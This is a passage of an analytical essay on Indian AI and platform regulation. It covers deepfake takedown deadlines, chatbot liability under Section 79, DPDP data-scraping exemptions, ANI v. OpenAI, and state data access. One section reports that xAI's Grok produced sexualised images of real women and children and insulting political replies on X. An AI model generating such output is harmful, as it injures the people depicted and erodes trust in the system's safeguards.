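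The three-hour deadline starts when a platform receives an order identifying the content, so the platform does not have to detect anything, but it has very little time to check whether the order is right. The Week's *From draft to notification* (2026) argues that the rules keep the form of the system in *Shreya Singhal*, in which a platform acts on an official notice, but change how it works in practice. WITNESS accepts fast removal of child abuse material and intimate images, for which the limit is two hours, but objects to it for alleged defamation because a platform will remove content first and review it later. During a protest or an election, an official could have a genuine video taken down as a fake, and the rules give the person who posted it no right to notice or appeal.

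Pahwa's September 2024 column is more relevant here than his articles on deepfakes, because the danger comes from the government's power over platforms. The government says it had already tightened its own procedure. An amendment in force since 15 November 2025 added safeguards meant to make removals "transparent, proportionate and accountable", according to Digital India, a government site. Those safeguards may restrain officials, but they do not give the user a hearing before the video is removed.

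The final rules also address perpetrators. Platforms must warn users that misusing synthetic content can lead to penalties, and may disclose an offender's identity to a person who claims to be the victim. WITNESS opposes such disclosure without a court order, because a politician could use a false complaint to unmask a journalist. Pahwa wants to hold the makers of deepfakes responsible, which requires identifying them, but it is safer to let a judge decide when to do so than to leave the decision to a platform.

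The rules have continued to change. In March, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology released its draft *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Second Amendment Rules* (2026) for comment. In May, the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2026) issued a notification about sending intermediaries notices of unlawful information. K (2026) wrote in November, in *How Deepfakes Have Become a Safety Threat*, that current platform regulations could not control non-consensual images.

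### Is a chatbot an intermediary?

All these rules are based on the assumption that users make content and companies carry it. But Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into X, generates content itself. In March 2025 Grok answered Indian users with Hindi slang, insults and blunt political opinions, and the ministry raised the matter with X. ThePrint observed at the time that countries originally gave safe harbour to companies that had almost no part in creating the content.

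A more serious case followed in January 2026, when people were asking Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children and the results appeared on X. The Wire reported that the ministry wrote to X about a "serious failure of platform-level safeguards" and gave it 72 hours to report what it had done. Outlook Business' *India Warns X of ‘Safe Harbour’ Loss after Grok-Generated Obscene Images Spread* adds that X risked losing its protection under Section 79 if it did not comply. According to Gulf News' *Musk says users, not Grok, are liable — but regulators aren’t convinced*, Musk said that people who prompted Grok to make illegal material would be legally responsible for it.

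The ministry called X's reply "inadequate". According to the Supreme Court Observer, the ministry wanted to know about prevention as well as removal, including Grok's design, the data that went into it and its filters. X then blocked more than 3,500 posts and deleted over 600 accounts, according to the OECD's *X Removes Obscene AI-Generated Content After Government Warning* (2026). The threat to safe harbour therefore seems to have worked, at least in getting posts removed. That counts against applying Pahwa's view that such threats are the wrong approach to every case. But his argument was about fakes that a platform cannot find among other people's uploads, and X had no such excuse here because its own system made the images and X could have prevented that.

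Pahwa is not known to have commented on either Grok episode. His closest statement is the July 2024 post on Meta's chatbot, in which he left open who was liable. Parts of the post help Musk's case. Pahwa explained that a chatbot tries to give users what they ask for, and that it is difficult for a company to tell a chatbot what not to say. But he also reported that Meta's chatbot refused when MediaNama asked it for disrespectful jokes. A company that can make its chatbot refuse some requests has at least some control over the output, and so probably some responsibility for it.

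Section 79 covers only third-party information, so on its wording a chatbot company has a weak claim to its protection. When a user types "a woman on a beach", the model supplies the face, the pose and everything else. The company can reply that its model is a tool like photo-editing software, which also carries out a user's instructions. That comparison is stronger when the user uploads a photograph and orders one specific change, as people did with Grok, than when the user asks an open question and gets an essay. Kushwaha (2026), in *Algorithmic Masquerade*, stresses that generative AI recreates content where an ordinary platform only hosts it.

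An article on the legal site Mondaq distinguishes platforms that only give access to someone else's AI from those that build AI into their own service. Under this approach, X could keep safe harbour for a deepfake that a user made elsewhere and uploaded, but lose it for an image that Grok made. The distinction is sensible, but a platform would again need reliable metadata to know which tool made each image.

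The February 2026 rules impose duties on intermediaries that offer tools for making synthetic content, which suggests that the ministry regards at least some AI generators as intermediaries. If so, a company that performs those duties could argue that it has safe harbour for what its model produces. The rules do not cover text, so Gemini's sentence about Modi would need no label, and they leave unclear whether Google was an intermediary for that sentence or its author.

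The government is now reviewing the question for its proposed AI law. *Outlook Business*, citing the *Business Standard* and the *Indian Express*, reports that officials are looking for gaps in the IT Act and considering whether AI companies should have the same immunity as social networks. They are also examining AI agents, which may cause harm without publishing anything. Manish Mohta, who runs Learningspiral.ai, told the magazine that liability should be "proportionate and shared" among developers, the businesses that use their models, and users.

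Sharing liability seems fair, but someone has to decide how much each party should bear. That would be relatively easy with Grok, because xAI owned both the chatbot and the platform. It is harder when a small company builds a customer-service chatbot on another firm's model. If the chatbot falsely accuses a customer of fraud, the customer can see only the small company, which did not train the model and may be unable to correct it.

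## Personal data, news content and state surveillance

Developers train chatbots on huge collections of text and pictures, much of it by or about people who weren't asked for permission. In his writing on both personal data and news, Pahwa repeatedly objects that making information public doesn't give everyone the right to take it. Indian law supports him more on news than on personal data. Copyright still covers an article after its publisher puts it online, but the DPDP Act stops protecting many personal facts once the person has made them public.

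### Personal data in public posts

In January 2024, The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) that OpenAI had removed an explicit ban on military use from its usage policy. In *On OpenAI and the use of AI in warfare*, Pahwa (2024) called this worrying because OpenAI had scraped so much public data from around the world. He feared that someone could use such data for surveillance, planning cyberattacks or recognising targets by their faces. He said he did not know what OpenAI intended and did not want to be alarmist, but he thought India was wrong to exempt publicly available personal data from its data protection law.

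The DPDP Act generally requires a company to have a person's consent, or one of a few other legal grounds, before it processes data about them. Section 3(c)(ii) exempts some public data from the Act entirely. According to IAPP's *Scraping public data in India*, the exemption covers data that people have made public themselves and data that someone else is legally required to publish. Social media posts, court records and parliamentary debates could therefore all fall outside the Act.

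Suppose a teacher in Pune writes a public blog post, under her own name, about living with diabetes, and mentions that a colleague has it too. An AI developer's crawler, a program that copies web pages automatically, saves the post for training. The Act does not apply to what the teacher wrote about herself, so the developer does not have to notify her or ask for her consent. It does apply to the sentence about the colleague, because the colleague did not publish it and no law required the teacher to. India Briefing advises companies to document why data qualifies for the exemption instead of assuming that everything online does. A developer whose crawler copies billions of pages is unlikely to check each sentence.

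The teacher may later delete the post. The DPDP Rules, which the government issued in November 2025 to fill in the Act's details, do not settle whether the exemption then ends. Law School Policy Review (2026) notes that they leave "made publicly available" undefined and do not address scraping or revocability.

The government has told Parliament that companies scraping public data still need consent. McDonald objects in *Legality of data scraping under Indian law* that this ignores the exemption. McDonald is probably right about the teacher's own data, since a minister's answer cannot change an Act, but the government is right about the colleague's. Pahwa, by contrast, overstated AI firms' freedom when he said, in an interview for The Federal's *DPDP rules*, that they can scrape publicly available personal data "without consequence". In practice he may be nearly right, because the colleague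 would first have to discover that the sentence was in a training set.

The case for the exemption is partly practical. No developer could find everyone who appears in a large web crawl and ask for their consent, and a strict consent rule would hurt small Indian companies more than foreign ones that have already trained their models. People who publish under their own names also expect strangers to read what they write. Pandey (2025) reported for MediaNama in *Meta Hopes India's DPDP Act and Copyright Provisions Can Attract AI Data Centres* that Meta hoped the exemption would help make India a friendly place to train models.

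The Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), an industry body, finds the exemption too uncertain. Inc42's *IAMAI Flags Concerns Over DPDP Act Clause Impacting AI Model Training* reports that IAMAI warned in a submission that limits on public data would hold back AI. Reliance Jio and Culver Max Entertainment dissented from the submission. In *IAMAI Bats For DPDP Act’s Exemption For AI Training*, MediaNama's reporter Bansal (2025) objected that IAMAI's appeal to competition with the United States and China "avoids deeper questions". Bansal's criticism is close to Pahwa's own position.

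Singapore has a narrower rule. Its law lets companies use public data without consent but does not exempt that data entirely, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Five ways in which the DPDPA could shape the development of AI* explains. A similar rule in India would answer the practical objection, because the developer would not have to contact the teacher before training. The developer would still have to protect her data, and Parliament could let her have it removed from future training sets.

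In the OpenAI post, Pahwa wanted rules restricting the use of public personal data for AI or for military purposes. Such rules could bind OpenAI, which serves customers in India, but a foreign army could still collect the same posts itself. His proposal to discourage Indian soldiers from using foreign AI tools would work better against the danger he described, because the surest protection is not to hand over the data. He recalled that soldiers had revealed their patrol routes by using Strava, a fitness app.

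He also wanted the government to find out what OpenAI had collected about Indians and, if necessary, force it to delete dangerous datasets. Deletion would come too late for models that had already learned from them, and he himself told The Federal that companies cannot easily "untrain" a model. AI Now Institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money* reports that OpenAI has since signed a deal with a maker of autonomous weapons. Pahwa was right to expect military work, but the deal does not show that OpenAI used Indians' personal data for it.

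In a post on toddlers and preschools, Pahwa wrote that with AI, "even if you're paying for something, you're still the product." If a preschool puts class photographs on its public page, the exemption should not cover them, because the preschool is not the child and has no legal duty to publish them. But if a mother reposts one on her own public account, a developer could argue that the exemption applies, because the Act's definition of the person the data is about includes a child's parents.

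The Act may not protect a toddler's reposted photograph, but it is much stricter about children who go online themselves. A company needs a parent's consent before it processes the data of anyone under 18. Pahwa told The Federal that this requirement was "deeply flawed". He said many Indian children are the main internet users in their homes, and some will lie about their age. He is right that the age limit is high, since a 17-year-old may need a parent's approval to open an account on a news site.

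Pahwa also complained that the Rules contain no exemption for journalism. Without one, a reporter investigating a politician's undisclosed property might need the politician's consent to hold records of it. He wants AI companies to have less freedom to use personal data and journalists to have more. The distinction is reasonable, because requiring consent would prevent much investigative reporting. However, MediaNama would benefit from an exemption, and someone would have to decide which YouTubers count as journalists.

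### Perplexity and the loss of readers

Perplexity, an AI search service, answers questions by compiling information from web pages. In *On Perplexity and the challenge it poses for Digital Media*, Pahwa (2024) admitted that he sometimes used it to read the news, but complained that a reader who gets all the key facts from Perplexity has no reason to visit the site that reported them. The publisher then loses advertising, subscriptions and the chance to turn a visitor into a regular reader. Publishers let ordinary search engines copy their pages because those search engines send them readers.

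Pahwa described Perplexity's summaries as plagiarism but did not accuse the company of breaking the law. He thought the summaries exposed a gap in the law, since copyright does not protect facts. He also said they add "zero original value". That is too harsh, because combining several reports to answer a particular question is useful to the reader, as Pahwa's own use of Perplexity suggests, though it does not pay for the reporting.

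Pahwa wanted a "permission check" before a developer copies published work into a training set. Pranesh Prakash, a former research director at the Centre for Internet and Society, had compared AI tools to a person who reads something and retells it in their own words. Pahwa answered that no person can read and reproduce material on such a scale. Scale explains why a machine might harm publishers more than a human reader would, but it does not show that the copying is already illegal. His argument therefore supports changing the law better than it supports a case under current law.

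Pahwa rejected several remedies that publishers have tried. He thought the "link taxes" of Canada and Australia, which make platforms pay for links to news, punished services that send readers to publishers. He argued that blocking AI crawlers was inadequate because some ignore the instruction and new models appear every day. He also opposed licensing deals, which he called "feeding the beast that is devouring them." But if no publisher should sell permission, his demand that permission be required would in effect be a ban on training with news.

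### ANI, YouTubers and OpenAI

A year later Pahwa wrote about aggressive copyright enforcement by Asian News International (ANI), an agency that sells text and video to other newsrooms. ANI had issued copyright strikes against YouTubers who used its clips, and a channel with three strikes can lose its account. The Reporters' Collective's *ANI finds business niche in copyright claims against YouTubers* describes one man who paid the full amount to save his channel. In return, ANI lifted the strikes and gave him a year's access to its content.

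Pahwa (2025), in *YouTube's copyright strikes system is broken*, said ANI was reportedly demanding 1.5 to 1.8 million rupees from one YouTuber, and that MediaNama had heard of demands as high as 4 million. He accepted ANI's right to enforce its copyright, but he thought many of the videos were lawful because the YouTubers used a few seconds of footage for commentary and nobody would watch them instead of ANI's report. He considered it a misuse of the system if ANI let violations accumulate and then issued three strikes at once to force a payment, as YouTubers alleged.

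Pahwa blamed YouTube most. American copyright law, which the company follows worldwide, does not require a three-strike rule, and YouTube explained fair use by American rather than Indian standards. He suggested relaxing the rule for very short clips and ending automatic deletion of channels. He also urged YouTubers to dispute claims, citing YouTube's figures showing that over 70% of disputes over Content ID claims succeeded in 2024. Claims from Content ID, YouTube's automatic matching system, usually block a video or redirect its advertising money, while strikes come from formal removal requests, so the 70% figure is a poor guide to what the YouTubers ANI targeted could expect.

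In the same article, Pahwa said he hoped ANI would win its copyright suit against OpenAI. He wrote that no news business would survive if AI companies could use its work for training and especially for AI summaries, and that most models had already "stolen" data. The same verb appears in the title of a newsletter post of 31 March 2026, which Ghost lists as *What AI cannot steal from creators*.

Pahwa's criticism of ANI is consistent with his criticism of Perplexity. In both cases he asks whether the new work adds something and whether people will use it in place of the original. A fifteen-minute commentary with a five-second clip passes that test, and on his account a summary that keeps readers from the source fails it. He therefore sides with publishers against AI companies, but not with every publisher that invokes copyright. The test works less well for AI training, where he has to rely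 on arguments about permission and scale, because copying an article into a training set does not by itself replace the article.

The Delhi High Court has considered a similar distinction in a case that ANI brought in 2024, alleging that OpenAI had used its content without permission both to train ChatGPT and to answer users. CMS's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OpCo LLC* (2026) sets out the arguments. OpenAI replied that training resembles reading, that copyright protects the wording of news but not the facts, and that it had blocked ANI's site from further training in October 2024. It also argued that an Indian court had no jurisdiction because the training took place abroad.

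On 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal refused ANI an interim injunction, which would have restrained OpenAI until the trial ended. India's Copyright Act permits "fair dealing" for listed purposes, including "private or personal use, including research". The judge held that a company's AI training could qualify as long as the data stayed in a closed space. He also provisionally found that OpenAI had used the articles only for training, that this did not harm ANI's business and that ChatGPT served the public interest. The suit continues.

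The judge treated ChatGPT's answers separately. He thought the disputed ones came from retrieval, in which the system looks up outside pages when a user asks a question, rather than from memorised training data. The answers he compared with ANI's articles, including an interview with the javelin thrower Neeraj Chopra, did not reproduce a substantial part of ANI's wording. This agrees with Pahwa's 2024 argument about Perplexity that copyright does not stop an AI service from restating facts.

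The ruling is less damaging to Pahwa's argument about lost readers. The judge noted that ANI had produced no evidence of lost revenue or market share, but ANI mostly sells to newsrooms, which cannot replace a video feed with a chatbot. A publisher that depends on website visitors, as MediaNama does, would be a better test of his argument, because it might be able to show that its traffic fell after an AI service began summarising its stories.

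ANI has appealed. *Delhi HC seeks OpenAI reply on ANI plea to temporarily restrain ChatGPT* (Srivastava, 2026) reports ANI's argument that the judge stretched "private or personal use" beyond what Parliament wrote. ANI also points out that OpenAI pays other publishers, including the Financial Times, for licences it would hardly need if training were fair dealing. The licensing argument has some force, although a company may buy a licence for easier access or to avoid a lawsuit. Pahwa told publishers not to sign such deals.

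OpenAI is also challenging part of the July ruling. On 21 November it asked the court to rule that Indian copyright law does not cover training on servers abroad, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI Training* (2026). The court listed the appeal for 5 December 2026. If OpenAI wins on this point, Indian publishers could lose their claim over most foreign models, even if training is not fair dealing.

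Pahwa may have invested in one of the companies supporting OpenAI in court. CMS identifies the company as Flux Labs, which runs an AI shopping platform called Zoop, and one of Pahwa's angel investments is also called Zoop. If they are the same, he publicly hoped that the side his own investment supported would lose.

### Royalties without permission

In December 2025, a government committee led by the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade completed a working paper proposing a compromise on copyright and generative AI. Thyagarajan explains in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that developers could train on any copyrighted work they had accessed lawfully but would have to pay royalties set under the law. The licence would be mandatory, so publishers could not refuse it.

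The July ruling takes a different approach, since fair dealing requires no payment. The judge said that needing licences from many sources would make building a language model uneconomic. That is a good objection to making each developer negotiate with thousands of publishers, but not to the committee's plan, which would replace those negotiations with a single scheme. Developers' costs would then depend on the royalty rate.

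The plan would give Pahwa only part of what he has asked for. Publishers would receive money but lose the right to refuse, and he insisted on permission in his 2024 column. His work advising Clairva.ai, which licenses video for AI training, suggests that he accepts some paid licensing, though presumably only with the owner's agreement. The plan also concerns training, while his strongest complaint is about summaries. A news site could collect its royalty every year and still lose its readers to an AI service that looks up and summarises its latest stories.

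For now, the proposal has no legal effect. The committee had promised a second paper by February 2026, but Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that the committee had not yet prepared one.

### Access by the state

Pahwa's objections to the state's use of data began with surveillance generally rather than AI. In a post about a television discussion at the end of 2023, he pointed out that India's new Telecommunications Act did not reform surveillance. The Act replaced an 1885 colonial telegraph law but still let senior officials, rather than judges, authorise the interception of messages.

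The DPDP Act also lets the central government exempt an agency from the whole Act on grounds such as national security or public order. Anyone investigating a crime is exempt from most of the Act's duties, including the duty to get consent. The state can process data to provide subsidies and other benefits without asking for consent each time. Rule 23 lets the government demand data from companies for specified purposes and, in security cases, forbid them to tell the person whose data it wants.

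Pahwa told The Federal that Rule 23 operates with "no oversight, no warrants, and no judicial scrutiny" and in effect makes companies extensions of state surveillance. He also thought the rule conflicted with the Supreme Court's 2017 judgment on the right to privacy, which protects citizens against the state. He is right that the rule does not require a judge's approval. A citizen could still challenge a demand in court, but only after finding out about it.

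Digi Yatra, a voluntary facial recognition system at Indian airports, illustrates how these powers could work, though the example is not Pahwa's. Passengers register their face and identity document in a phone app and share these details with the airport before a flight. The airport's cameras then match each passenger's face to the booking at each gate. The system's policy is to delete the airport's copy within 24 hours of departure. If an official demanded the record under Rule 23 on security grounds on the day of the flight, and ordered the operator to keep the demand secret, the state could compare the passenger's photograph with pictures from a protest, even though the passenger had shared it to get through the airport faster.

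The government can argue that investigators cannot warn a suspect before collecting evidence. That justifies keeping the demand secret for a time, but not letting officials decide alone. A judge could approve the demand in private, and the government could tell the passenger after the investigation.

Without such a procedure, a passenger who suspected misuse would have to complain to the Data Protection Board before going to court. Pahwa doubts that the Board can act independently, because the government appoints its members, and he considers four members too few for 1.4 billion people. Even an independent Board could do little if the government had exempted the agency from the Act, because the agency could not then be in breach of it.
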